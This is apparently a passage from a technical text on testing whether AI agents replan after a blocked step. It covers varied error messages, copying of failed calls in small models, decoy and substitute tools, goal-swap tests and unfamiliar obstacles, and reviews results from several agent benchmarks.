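An agent may also find a remedy that works without identifying the cause. Gogleva and colleagues tested this with simulated organisms, each a network of 20 invented genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. A hidden fault held one gene at a high or low level or kept one signal permanently on, which pushed at least one trait out of its healthy range. The agent could run up to 31 experiments, such as blocking a gene and observing the traits. It had to commit to a diagnosis before testing a repair, so it could not use a successful repair to revise the diagnosis.

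Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them.

| Agent | Repair score | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 15% |
| Fixed procedure that blocks each gene once | 70% | 10% |
| No repair | 15% | – |

The gap is possible because changing one gene can compensate for a fault in another. Clark and colleagues, whose agents also submitted a diagnosis before a repair, found a smaller gap in cloud software. Across combinations of agent and model, diagnosis succeeded in 38.1% to 72.6% of cases and repair in 40.4% to 78.5%.

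The agents could get enough evidence to diagnose most of the simulated organisms. Of the 60 organisms, which varied in difficulty, 14 had only one fault that fitted the initial symptoms. In another 39, other faults fitted too, but the available experiments could rule them out. The other seven had a rival fault that no experiment could rule out.

The agents chose experiments that would separate the rival explanations only slightly more often than random selection would have (24.1% of choices, compared with 19.2%). Still, 91% of sessions included at least one such experiment before the diagnosis, but only 30% of those sessions ended with the right answer.

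Gogleva and colleagues then gave all seven models the same experimental records to find out where their reasoning failed. When the models were also given two candidate faults and the result each would produce in every experiment, they chose the right fault in 88% to 100% of cases. Without those expected results, they were right in only 51% to 74% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The main difficulty was therefore working out what each fault would cause. A blocked agent could have the same difficulty with a log full of raw measurements, but not with a log entry that reads "login expired".

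Agents also correctly diagnosed the fault in 71% of sessions where they had pushed the faulty gene or signal in both directions, compared with 4% where they had pushed it in only one. The contrast may have made the fault easier to recognise, or agents that already suspected the right component may have tested it more thoroughly.

A repair without a correct diagnosis is weak evidence of replanning. The fixed procedure in the table scored 70% on repair, higher than GPT-5.1, by blocking each gene once and adding up the effects. A tester who looked only at repairs could easily mistake this kind of procedure for an agent that understood the fault.

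But an agent that makes such a repair may still be replanning. It can learn from its experiments that lowering a certain gene restores a trait, and choose that repair for its effect. It has then based its choice on the evidence and the goal, without knowing what went wrong. Opus's perfect repair score suggests that it used its results better than the fixed procedure did. However, agents could also spend leftover experiments on testing repairs, so trial and error may explain some of the successes.

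To find out whether an agent responded to the cause of a fault, a tester can take two faults that produce the same symptoms in the same organism and try the agent's repair for each one on the other. If both repairs work on both faults, their success does not show that the agent responded to the cause. If each repair works only on its own fault, and the agent reliably chooses the right one, its choice must have depended on evidence about the cause, even if it named the wrong gene.

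## Changing what the error message says

A tester can also run the opposite experiment, keeping the cause of the block the same and changing only the error message. This tests whether the agent uses the information it receives. Suppose the login has expired in every run of the sales example, and the export tool returns one of five messages.

| Message | Agent that uses the information | Stock routine |
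|---|---|---|
| No detail: "Export failed" | Looks for the cause, or tries the likeliest remedy | Starts its list |
| The cause: "Export failed: login expired" | Renews the login | Same list, or its stock move for an expired login |
| The cause and a correct step: "Export failed: login expired. Renew the login" | Renews the login | Same list, or the suggested step |
| The cause and a wrong step: "Export failed: login expired. Use the overflow folder" | Renews the login, perhaps after trying the folder once | Same list, or the suggested step |
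| A message from an unrelated failure: "Export failed: folder full" | Tries the overflow folder, then looks for another cause | Same list, or its stock move for a full folder |

A routine that ignores the wording is easy to detect, because its moves are the same after all five messages.

Replacing the error message with one from an unrelated failure can distinguish a replanning agent from a routine that has a stock move for each common phrase. Suppose the login has expired, but the error message is the one for a full folder. Both try the overflow folder first, which fails because of the expired login. The replanning agent now has evidence that the message is wrong, so it should open the log and then renew the login. The routine tries the next item on its list for full folders.

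### Why small models repeat a failed call

An agent may fail to use a message because other text in the prompt has a stronger effect on its next call. *Feedback That Backfires* measured this in small models, starting from the point in a task just before a call that will fail. Let *C* be the prompt at that point, *a* the failing call and *o* the error it produces. The scaffold normally adds both *a* and *o* to the prompt. The corrective gain is

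*G* = log P(*a* | *C*) − log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *o*),

where P is the probability that the model writes *a* next. A positive gain means that the record of the failure made the call less likely. A negative gain means that it made the call more likely.

The record puts the text of the call into the prompt, where the model can copy it, and it also marks the call as failed. To separate these effects, the experiment included a version with a neutral acknowledgement, *o*₀, such as "Call recorded", in place of the error. The two terms are:

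- Copying term = log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *o*₀) − log P(*a* | *C*)
- Meaning term = log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *o*) − log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *o*₀)

The copying term and the meaning term add up to −*G*. Suppose the probability that the model writes the call is 0.02 before the attempt, 0.08 after the neutral record and 0.10 after the failure record. The copying term is log(0.08/0.02), or 1.39, and the meaning term is log(0.10/0.08), or 0.22, so *G* is −1.61. If the model had used the error to avoid the call, the meaning term would be negative.

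The paper covers six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. All six worked in a simulated office with 12 tools, and the three smallest also repaired short Python programs. Each failing call was a correct call with one mistake added deliberately, such as a misspelled tool name or a missing argument, so every model faced the same failures.

The gain was negative for all six models. In the office, the experimenter compared four possible next calls: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The failed call's share of their combined probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the failure. This share is not the chance that the agent will repeat the call. For two of the models, the share rose to 0.25 and 0.30, but the failed call was never their most likely output.

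The copying term accounted for 83% of the effect. In the office, the meaning term was slightly positive, possibly because an error often names the tool and argument again. In program repair it was slightly negative, so the error pushed the models away from the failed program, but the copying term was typically about 61 times as large.

Copying also made the correct call more likely, since it shares most of its text with the failed one, but the failed call's probability rose more.

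Further tests on two of the models changed how the prompt recorded the failure. The table gives the change in the log-probability of repeating the call, compared with the usual record. A change of −0.69 halves the probability.

| Change to the record | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Shorten the error to a category name | −0.28 |
| Add a hint that names the right argument | −0.20 |
| Add an instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.07 |
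| Quote the failed call again in the error | +0.71 |
| Record the same failure twice | +3.33 |
| Record the failure of a different wrong call | −13.71 |
| Replace the call with a description of the error | −16.37 |
| Replace the call and the error with "attempt 1 failed" | −18.62 |

The first three changes had effects too small to distinguish from zero. Quoting the call again had a clear effect only on the smaller of the two models. Removing the call's text greatly reduced the probability of repeating the call, whether or not the record described the error.

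An identical retry by a small model is therefore weak evidence that the model expects the block to clear or that it follows a stock rule such as "after an error, repeat once", because the model may just be copying the failed call. To check for copying, a tester can replace the text of the failed call with a description of what went wrong. If the retries mostly disappear, copying probably caused them.

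Deleting the whole failed attempt is a poor control. With the smallest Qwen model in the study, it raised the share of failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one from 31% to 80%. Deleting the attempt restored the prompt that had produced the failed call, and the model always wrote its most likely output. This agrees with the earlier *DeLoop* result, in which Qwen3-8B repeated its latest call far more often when the record of that call was removed.

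Preventing exact repeats does not make the model reconsider. When a filter stopped the same Qwen model from repeating a failed call, exact repeats fell to 8%, but the model still completed only 42% of its tasks. In one run, it kept the failed call and added parts of the error message as an extra argument. The wording of these calls was new, but they belonged to the same route class.

The paper does not establish that frontier models behave this way. Within each model family, larger models showed a weaker effect. A line fitted to the six models reaches zero effect at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and the paper argues against using it as a forecast.

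### How capable agents respond to causes and suggestions

Experiments with larger models showed that the error message can strongly affect what an agent does. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models on tools like those agents use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. They created 168 scenarios, 24 for each of seven types of failure. In each scenario, the agent received one of six error messages and continued from the same saved state. It could call the task's tools but had no terminal, browser or clock.

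The message made almost no difference for four types of failure: a value in the wrong format, a missing field, a call to the wrong tool and a reference to something that did not exist. The agent could see the mistake in its own call, so it did not need the message. To measure how much an agent uses the message, a tester should therefore choose failures that the agent cannot diagnose from the call alone.

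The table shows the average percentage of runs in which the five models recovered from the other three types. Every message with a suggested step also gave the cause.

| Message | Expired login | Missing permission | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detail | 61 | 0 | 59 |
| Cause only | 82 | 0 | 5 |
| Correct step, general wording | 84 | 28 | 6 |
| Correct step, naming the tool to call | 84 | 53 | 88 |
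| Wrong step that the agent could carry out | 81 | 0 | 66 |
| Step that needed something the agent lacked | 45 | 0 | 8 |

Naming the cause in the error message helped agents when their login had expired. They had logged in earlier in the conversation, so they could infer that they should log in again. Adding the correct step to the message made almost no further difference, which suggests that they did not need it.

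Telling agents that they had hit a rate limit led most of them to stop. Repeating the call would have worked immediately in these scenarios, so an agent with a stock rule of repeating once after any error would have recovered every time. But an agent that knows it has reached a limit and has no way to wait has a reason to stop. The fall in recovery from 59% to 5% is therefore good evidence that the agents used the message, even though using it made them fail more often. A tester who measured only recovery could mistake this response for rigidity.

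The general error message for rate limits was "Wait before retrying." A message that named the call to repeat raised recovery from 6% to 88%, although it gave the agents no new way to wait. The agents may have known the cause but lacked permission to try again.

A suggestion could also make agents abandon a repair they could make. For an expired login, the suggested step was a terminal command, "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth". The agents could not run it, but they still had a working login tool.

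| Model | Recovery with the cause only | Recovery with the terminal command added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 57% |

The recovery rate fell the most for GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model. When another model deleted the command from the message before Astra read it, Astra's recovery rate returned to 75%, so the command caused the drop.

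Xu and Wu call this literal compliance: the agent treats the suggested step as the repair and gives up when it cannot carry it out. Another possible explanation is that a terminal command suggested to Astra that a person had to authorise the login. In 48 of Astra's 68 runs without a repair, its final message left the repair to the user, which fits both explanations. The pattern across models also comes from five models made by one company, which differ in more than capability.

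The agents coped much better when the error message suggested a wrong step that they could carry out, such as closing a ticket when the task was to create one. When logins had expired, agents recovered 81% of the time, almost the same as when the message gave only the cause. But the recovery rate includes both agents that ignored the suggestion and agents that tried it before logging in. To measure whether agents follow wrong suggestions, a tester has to classify the first move they make after the error.

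In a survey of 150 widely used MCP servers, 949 of 3,001 error messages included a suggested next step, and about half of those steps depended on something the server could not observe, such as whether the caller had a terminal. A tester who copies messages from existing tools may therefore be testing whether the agent follows suggestions as well as whether it can diagnose the error.

### Why the mismatched message is the right control

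Comparing a detailed error message with a bare one cannot show that the agent used the detail. Suppose an agent renews the login in 30% of runs after "Export failed" and in 60% after "Export failed: login expired". It may be responding to the stated cause, or it may renew the login more often after any detailed message.

"Export failed: folder full" is a better comparison because it has the same form and about the same length but calls for a different remedy. If the agent still renews the login in 60% of runs, the content of the message made no difference. If it renews the login in 10% and uses the overflow folder in most of the others, the content affected its choice. The tester should also keep the bare message, because the mismatched one may mislead the agent into choosing the correct remedy less often.

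*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) used this kind of control in a related setting. A small model received the record of one failure and revised either an agent's written instructions or the code it used. The study tested whether the revised agent could then solve a target task that it had failed before. The record showed the agent's failure on the target task, another failure from the same category, or one from a different category.

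The table shows how often the revised agent solved the target. Each range covers two versions of the experiment, one in which the model could rewrite everything and one in which it could change only a single part.

| What the model revised | Target's own failure | Same category | Different category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Qwen3-4B | 60–69% | 41–47% | 26–31% |
| Instructions, Phi-4-mini | 28–35% | 18–32% | 26–29% |
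| Code of a tool-using agent | 15–56% | 18–54% | 6–17% |

Qwen3-4B did 20.0 points better with the target's own failure than with another failure from the same category (95% interval of 8.5 to 31.8 points). Phi-4-mini did 6.7 points better, a difference that chance could explain.

For the tool-using agent, a failure record from the same category worked as well as the target's own. Failures within a category often had the same cause, such as code that read only the first page of a customer's orders, so either record pointed to the same repair. A record from a different category helped much less. Failures of different tasks may share a cause, so the control has to come from a failure with a different cause.

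Other hints can reveal the remedy. In one version of the Qwen experiment, the instructions included a harmful rule for rounding arithmetic results. When the experimenter allowed changes only to the arithmetic instructions, the revised agent solved 65% of new questions affected by the rule, even though the failure record came from another category. With the same kind of record but freedom to rewrite everything, the revised agent solved 8%. The restriction had revealed which instructions needed changing. In a blocked task, an unusual tool name or a newly added login tool could have the same effect.

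In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents revise agent code after seeing a failed task. An analysis by He found no sign that the failure steered the revision. The new agent solved the task that had prompted the change in 8.3% of 145 revisions, and solved 11.6% of the other tasks the old agent had failed. But the instructions asked for general improvements, and a revision that helped equally with every failed task would show no difference on this measure.

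A revision can use the evidence and still do harm. In an earlier experiment with Qwen3-4B, revisions of sound instructions fixed the failure shown to the model 52% of the time and other failures 27% of the time. But they lowered the overall score by 19 points, often because the model had also rewritten a rule about the length and format of answers.

All these changes took place between runs, so they are only indirect evidence about how an agent chooses its next move after a block.

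### Notices that list possible substitutes

A message can also describe the agent's remaining options. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes software that compares each tool result with patterns learned from normal runs. If a result breaks a pattern, for example with a negative price, the software attaches a notice that names the problem and lists tools the agent could use next. The agent can ignore the notice.

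With the notices, the share of completed runs rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across two DeepSeek and two Qwen models on 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults. In a separate test, MiniMax M3 had a similar increase, from 5 to 20 of the 80 tasks completed. All runs used ToolMaze's failure-aware prompt.

Most of the measured gain in ToolMaze seems to have come from the list of tools. In one control, the researchers attached a general caution to every tool result, with or without the list. The two DeepSeek models together completed 29 of 114 runs with no notice, 30 with the caution alone and 43 with the caution and the list. In another control, the researchers kept the list and compared a specific diagnosis with a general caution. The agents completed 40 of 114 runs with the diagnosis and 43 with the caution. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more, so the diagnosis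 may still have a smaller benefit.

The agents' first moves after a notice also suggest that the list mattered. Across 484 notices, they called a listed substitute 48.6% of the time, called another tool 33.5% of the time, repeated the original call 14.0% of the time, and made no further call 3.9% of the time.

These figures are weak evidence that the agents worked out a new route. The notices listed at least two options in 91.5% of cases, but one was always the original tool. A notice with two options therefore named only one substitute, which an agent could choose just by following the list. Alternatively, the agents may have used the list as information they lacked, since the ordinary tool descriptions did not show which tools could replace each other.

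The list of substitutes cannot explain every gain. In a simulated shop, the notice described the problem and advised the agent to verify the result or recover, but listed no substitutes. On tasks where an order had an impossible status, DeepSeek V4 Flash's completions still rose from 6 to 20 out of 50. That increase must have come from the warning, the diagnosis or both.

### Using information or obeying a suggestion

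A tester can separate the two by comparing the agent's first remedy after three versions of the error message: one that states only the cause, one that adds a correct step, and one that adds a wrong step the agent can carry out. The figures below are illustrative shares of runs in which the agent's first remedy is to renew the expired login.

| Agent | Cause alone | Correct step | Wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
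| Uses the cause | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Obeys the suggestion | 30% | 95% | 5% |
| Ignores the message | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The difference between the last two columns measures how much the suggestion changes the agent's choice. It is 10 points for the agent that uses the cause and 90 for the agent that obeys the suggestion. The first column shows whether the agent can find the remedy without a suggestion.

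Following a suggestion in an error message can be sensible, since a tool's developer often knows how to fix it. Following one wrong suggestion is therefore weak evidence that an agent obeys blindly. The evidence is stronger if the agent has already seen that the suggested step cannot work, or if it repeats the step after it fails.

A stock response to "login expired" would also produce the first row of the table. To rule this out, the tester can replace the phrase with facts and leave the agent to infer the cause, as in "Session started 25 hours ago; sessions last 24 hours". This message contains no instruction and is less likely to match a familiar error. If the agent renews the login after this message, but not after "Session started 2 hours ago; sessions last 24 hours", its choice depends on what the message implies.

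For notices like those in ToolMaze, the tester can add a decoy to the list, such as a tool that returns last month's sales figures when the task needs this month's. The tool descriptions should make the difference clear. If an agent chooses the decoy as often as the real substitute, it is following the list without checking whether the tool helps achieve the goal.

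## Disabling the preferred tool or step and watching what replaces it

An agent that checks whether a suggested tool serves the goal should also be able to find a replacement when nobody suggests one. A tester can measure this by disabling the agent's preferred tool or step and controlling which alternatives remain. A replanning agent looks for an alternative that provides what the lost one contributed to the goal, whereas a stock routine takes the next item on its list or whichever one looks most like the old one.

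### What to disable and what to leave open

In the sales example, the tester might start with 20 unblocked runs. If the agent uses the export tool in 18 of them, that tool is its preferred one. The tester then makes the tool fail permanently for every format and leaves one alternative open. The table lists the alternatives from most to least similar to the export tool.

| Alternative | Example | What the agent has to work out |
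|---|---|---|
| Same interface, different name | A tool that takes the same inputs and saves the same spreadsheet in the same folder | That the tool does the same job |
| Different interface | A tool that runs short programs, including ones that write spreadsheets | How to express the job in a new form |
| Chain of tools | One tool writes the figures to a text file, another converts the file to a spreadsheet, and another uploads it | That the tools do the job together, though none does it alone |
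| Different intermediate step | One tool copies last month's report within the folder, and another refreshes its figures from the database | That the task doesn't need an export |

Each alternative needs its own set of runs, much as ToolMaze separates one-step substitutes from replacement chains. If all four are available at once, the agent will probably take the renamed tool, and the tester will learn nothing about the others.

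The agent will usually succeed less often as the alternatives become more distant, partly because a longer route gives it more chances to make a mistake. The control described earlier, in which the tester tells the agent which alternative to use, distinguishes trouble finding a route from trouble carrying it out.

### What counts as a functional equivalent

A replacement is functionally equivalent to the lost step if it produces every result that the goal or a later step needed from that step, without breaking any other condition of the task. It doesn't have to produce the lost step's other results.

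Suppose the export tool writes a spreadsheet, removes customers' names from it, saves it in the finance department's folder and creates a preview image. Nobody uses the preview, so *N* contains only the other three results. A program that writes an identical spreadsheet to the agent's own disk isn't equivalent, because the department never receives it. A tool that saves the spreadsheet in the right folder but leaves the names in isn't equivalent either, although a tester who checked only that the file had arrived would count it as a success.

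The tester should therefore list the members of *N* before the runs and check each one afterwards. Conditions such as removing the names are easy to overlook because the preferred tool met them automatically. The tester can expect the agent to preserve such a condition only if the instructions or the tool's description mention it.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, use a formal version of this idea, which lets a program find every valid route through a simulated shop's tools. Each tool needs certain types of information and returns another type. If *S* is the set of types the agent already has, it can use a tool when

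*D*_in ⊆ *S*,

where *D*_in is the set of types the tool needs. Afterwards, the agent has *S* ∪ *D*_out, where *D*_out is what the tool returns. Any sequence of tools that ends with the requested information is a valid route.

For example, an agent can trace a delivery attempt to its order number through either the shipment number or a warehouse request number. If the shipment lookup tool breaks, the warehouse route is equivalent because the rest of the task needs only the order number. This definition of equivalence covers only what the agent knows, so for tasks that change files or accounts, the tester has to add conditions such as removing the names.

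### Similar names and decoys

Substitutes usually resemble the tools they replace, so an agent can choose correctly by picking the tool with the most similar name or description, without considering what the task requires. The tester can check for this by adding a decoy, a tool that resembles the disabled one but can't do its job.

Suppose the lost tool is called "export_report". The tester offers a real substitute, which saves the report in the folder, and a decoy, which saves a blank report template there. In half the runs, chosen at random, the real substitute is called "save_report" and the decoy is called "publish_to_folder". In the other half, the tester swaps the names. The tool descriptions are accurate in every run. The table gives illustrative shares of runs in which the agent chooses the real substitute.

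| Agent | Real substitute has the similar name | Decoy has the similar name |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses by function | 95% | 90% |
| Chooses by name | 95% | 10% |

Without the second condition, the two agents would look the same. The tester should also vary how closely the wording of each description matches the lost tool's description.

A tool's position in the agent's history is another confound. Liu and colleagues found that, in failed runs with blocked tools, 63.6% of the calls that made no progress used tools from the agent's recent searches. When a useful working tool was available, the agent had often found it much earlier. A tester should therefore randomise the order in which the substitute and the decoy appear.

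In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend that a decoy tool belong to the same setting as the real tools and follow the same naming convention, but be no use for the goal. If the user wants to book a flight, a tool that shows the seat map would qualify.

They added between two and ten such decoys to tasks in which no tool had failed. Accuracy changed by anywhere from -6.7 to +3.7 percentage points when models had to choose only their next steps, but GPT-5's accuracy fell by 22 points when it had to write a whole plan in advance. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because the judge counted any use of a decoy as an error.

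Decoys may be too easy if an agent can rule them out by reading their descriptions. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, tools with a related but different function made up at most 3% of the faulty or misleading replacements that each of four models called, and GPT-5.4 never called one. A harder decoy produces some but not all of the results in *N*, like the tool that saves the report without removing the names.

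### How often agents take a close substitute

Sun and colleagues tested the nearest kind of alternative in 300 cases. Each case starts with the record of a partly completed task, which ends with an error showing that an essential tool is broken. The list of available tools includes a designated substitute with the same function and a different name. For example, "GetAtmosphericPollutionData" replaces "FetchAirQualityAPI". The model chooses one next action, and a judge model puts it in one of five categories:

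- **Replace:** it calls the designated substitute.
- **Alter:** it calls another tool that could reasonably help with the task.
- **Retry:** it calls the broken tool again, with the same or different arguments.
- **Refuse:** it says that it cannot continue.
- **Other:** it does anything else, such as calling a tool that does not exist.

The table shows the results for six of the 12 models, as percentages of cases.

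| Model | Replace | Alter | Retry | Refuse | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.0 | 18.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 77.7 | 16.7 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 76.3 | 17.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3 | 28.3 | 24.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 46.3 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 37.7 | 38.3 | 15.7 | 0.0 | 8.3 |

Two models chose the designated substitute in over 77% of cases, and three did so in under 45%. Sun and colleagues treat replacement as the best response and read the lower rates as a sign that those models struggle to adapt. But they also instruct the judge to count "alter" as correct. With the two categories combined, GPT-4o scores 88.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 96.3%, so the gap between them shrinks from 36 points to 8. Gemini 2.5 Flash still scores only 72.6%, because it called the broken tool again in almost a quarter of cases.

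The "alter" category is also hard to interpret. A model gets this label whether it has found its own way around the failure or is working on another part of the task before replacing the tool. The test ends after one action, so it can't distinguish the two.

Even a replacement rate of 78% is weak evidence of replanning. The substitute did the same job as the broken tool, and the test added no decoy tools, so a model could score well by always calling the tool with the most similar description.

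Another of the benchmark's tests suggests that some models choose tools without checking that they are adequate. Sun and colleagues removed the tools for an essential job, such as counting objects, and told the models they had to use a tool for it, so the right response was to refuse. GPT-5 refused in 75% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3VL-235B refused in only 16% and 7%, although both had chosen the designated substitute in more than three-quarters of the broken-tool cases. The two tests aren't closely comparable, because this one required a whole plan rather than a single action, but the result is still a good reason to include runs in which only decoys remain.

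### When only a longer route remains

PlanBench-XL covers the more distant alternatives. It has 327 tasks, such as finding the payment account behind an order, and each needs at least five tool calls. The agent cannot see the full list of 1,665 tools, so it has to search for them. If a search would return a blocked tool, the benchmark returns one or more replacements instead. There are three types:

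- An explicit failure looks like the original tool but returns an error when the agent calls it.
- An implicit failure also looks like the original but returns an impossible value, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund.
- A misleading tool works as described but does a different job, such as returning the status of the order instead of the refund.

GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of the tasks when nothing was blocked and 11.4% under the most severe blocking. It scored about 30% under the standard blocking, which aims to leave a single valid route open, but just above 10% when only the longest valid route was open. Every model tested did much worse when only the longest route was open than when only the shortest was.

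These results show that agents cope better with short detours than long ones, but they don't show that replanning is the cause. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 59% of five-step routes and 35% of ten-step routes, even if it always knows which route to take. Accuracy also generally fell on longer tasks without blocks. To measure how much of the drop on long detours comes from replanning, a tester would need runs in which the agent is told the longest route.

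The blocks are also in place from the start and are the same for every agent, whichever route it prefers. This makes the comparison between models fair, but an agent that fails may have had trouble finding any route, rather than replacing one it had already chosen.

The agents' behaviour gives some evidence that they struggled to choose between routes. In failed runs with blocks, the agent had already found a working tool that could have moved it forward before 71.1% of the calls that made no progress. Even when the experimenters told agents to keep exploring after a wrong answer, up to five times per task, most models gained less than five points.

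Of the three types of replacement, implicit failures lowered accuracy the most. After calling a tool that failed implicitly, agents used its false value in a later call in 42.2% of cases. They never used an explicit error message this way. Testers studying how agents choose substitutes should therefore use explicit failures, because an agent that hasn't noticed the loss of a tool has no reason to replace it.

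GPT-5.4 also tended to fail in the same way whether or not tools were blocked. Excluding failures caused by invalid calls, it ended 77.3% of its failed runs without blocks and 80.6% of those with blocks by saying it could not find the answer, even though it had been told that every task had a solution. This looks like a stock response to being stuck, although the figures don't show how thoroughly it searched before stopping.

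### Changes in the middle of a task

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *CostBench*, change the situation after the agent has started. The agent plans part of a trip, such as choosing a restaurant, by completing a fixed series of steps. Some tools carry out one step, while others combine several consecutive steps. Each tool has a price, and the agent has to reach the goal as cheaply as possible. The benchmark can introduce four kinds of change:

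| Change | What happens | Does the agent receive a message about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban tool | A particular tool stops being available | Yes |
| Preference change | The user wants something different | Yes |
| Cost change | The prices of the tools change | No |
| Remove tools | Combined tools of a certain length disappear | No |

Liu, Qian and colleagues designed all four so that the agent can still reach the goal. This is possible because each task can be completed by several routes. Suppose a task has five steps and there is a tool for every group of consecutive steps, but no single tool does all five. A route is a way of dividing the five steps into consecutive groups. There are four places to divide them, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 routes, excluding the undivided one.

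If a combined tool disappears, the agent can carry out its steps one at a time. If a single-step tool disappears, the agent can use a combined tool that covers that step and the one next to it. It may have to repeat a step, but it keeps the information it has already gathered, so it can still run the combined tool. Changes in prices or preferences don't remove any tools. At least one route therefore remains after any single change of these kinds. Several bans in the same run could remove every tool that performs a particular step, so a tester who uses more than one should check the routes again after each.

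The cost change is a useful addition to the tests with broken tools, because the agent's preferred tool still works but may no longer be the best choice. When nothing changed during the task, GPT-5 exactly followed the cheapest route in 95.5% of five-step tasks and under 75% of the hardest tasks. When prices changed partway through, it did so in about 35%.

That fall can include tasks that GPT-5 completed, because an exact match requires the same sequence of calls as the cheapest route, and a sensible replacement that costs slightly more counts as a failure. In the five-step tasks without changes, GPT-4o completed 90.3% but matched the cheapest route in only 13.7%. The agent also gets no message about the change, as when the working tools changed silently in the set-shifting experiment, so it may keep to its old route because it has not noticed the new prices.

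The preference change gives the agent a new goal but leaves its tools working. It can show whether the agent revises its plan for a new goal, but not whether the goal affects which substitute the agent chooses for a broken tool.

### Changing the goal and keeping the block

The goal-swap test keeps the same block in every run but changes the task's purpose so that a previously useful substitute no longer serves it. This resembles outcome devaluation because the substitute still works but its result has lost its value.

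Suppose spreadsheet exports always fail, but the agent can still save the report as a PDF or as a CSV file, a plain-text table that many programs can read. In a random half of the runs, the report is for the finance director to read, and in the rest it is for an accounting program to import. A spreadsheet would have worked for both. A PDF suits the director, but the program can't import it. The table shows how often two illustrative agents choose the PDF.

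| Agent | Report for the director | Report for the program |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a stock substitute | 85% | 85% |
| Responds to the goal | 85% | 10% |

A tester who used only the director's report would think both agents had found a suitable alternative. The program's report shows that one agent chooses a PDF whatever the report is for.

The two versions of the task should have the same tools, error message and evidence about the cause. The instructions should state the purpose but not the format, and a document the agent can open should list the formats each reader accepts. The tester should also run both versions without the block, to check that the agent doesn't already choose a PDF for the director when spreadsheets work.

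An intermediate result, such as a fall from 85% to 50%, may mean that the agent opened the document in only some of the runs. As with the export log, the tester should report how often the agent opened the document and, separately, what it chose after opening it.

A shift from PDF to CSV could still come from a stock association, because programs often import CSV files. To rule this out, the tester can run another set in which the document reverses the requirements, stating that the accounting program imports only PDF forms and the director's device opens only text files. An agent that uses these facts should choose the PDF for the program and the CSV file for the director, while one that relies on the association will make the same choices as before.

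The tester can also add a case where the goal doesn't require the blocked step. If the director only wants the month's total in a reply, the agent can query the database and answer without exporting anything. If the agent tries to export anyway, fails, and then produces a PDF, it is running through fallback moves that the goal does not require.

If the goal strongly affects the agent's choice, a few runs can show it. For example, if the agent chooses the PDF in nine of ten runs for the director and one of ten for the program, a difference at least that large would occur about 0.1% of the time if the purpose had no effect. Showing that an agent ignores the goal takes many more runs. If it chooses the PDF in 17 of 20 runs for each purpose, the margin of error on the difference is about 22 percentage points. At the same rates, with 100 runs for each purpose, the margin is about 10 points.

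## Obstacles for which the model is unlikely to have a learned response

Timeouts, missing packages and denied permissions are common in language models' training text, usually alongside the standard fix: wait and retry, install the package, or ask for access. An agent that applies the right fix may have recalled it rather than worked it out. Giving several causes the same error message doesn't fully prevent this, because a model can have a learned response to "login expired" whether it appears in a log or in the error message. To rule out recall, a tester needs obstacles with a fix that is unlikely to appear in the training text but that the agent can still work out from its surroundings.

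Many standard test environments don't meet this requirement. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes two of them, ALFWorld (a simulated household) and ScienceWorld (simulated science tasks), as largely compatible with what models learned in training.

### Four ways to build an unfamiliar obstacle

The simplest method is to invent a tool and state its rules in a manual. The export tool in the sales example could require a "vell", which another tool called "mib" issues. Like an error message, the manual should state facts, such as "A vell covers ten exports. Each call to mib issues a new vell", and leave out the remedy. Even an invented tool may be a familiar one under a new name, since a vell is much like a prepaid allowance.

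Testers can also change a rule that the model probably knows. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026) keeps the facts of an environmental law case the same but alters the legal provision, for instance by changing the range of fines, so that a remembered rule can give the wrong answer. Another method is to hide the rule. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents have to design their own probes to discover it. Some rules require every input to clear a threshold, for example, while others require only one to do so.

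The weakness of changing the rules is that an agent may reasonably mistake a surprising result for a fault in the environment. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model not to assume a fault and to consider what hidden rules could explain the result. The prompt also reveals that the obstacle may be unusual, so testers who use it should include it in every condition.

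A program can also generate the tasks. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 270 escape-room puzzles made this way. The program starts with the final tool and works backwards. For each input the tool needs, it picks another tool that can produce that input, and it repeats this until the puzzle is large enough. It discards any puzzle with the same structure as an earlier one. Each puzzle is new, but all of them use the same 32 types of tool, so a model trained on enough of them could learn a general procedure for solving them.

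The last method removes familiar words. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave the parts of their tasks random four-character names, such as "D7UX", instead of labels like A, B and C, which could suggest an order.

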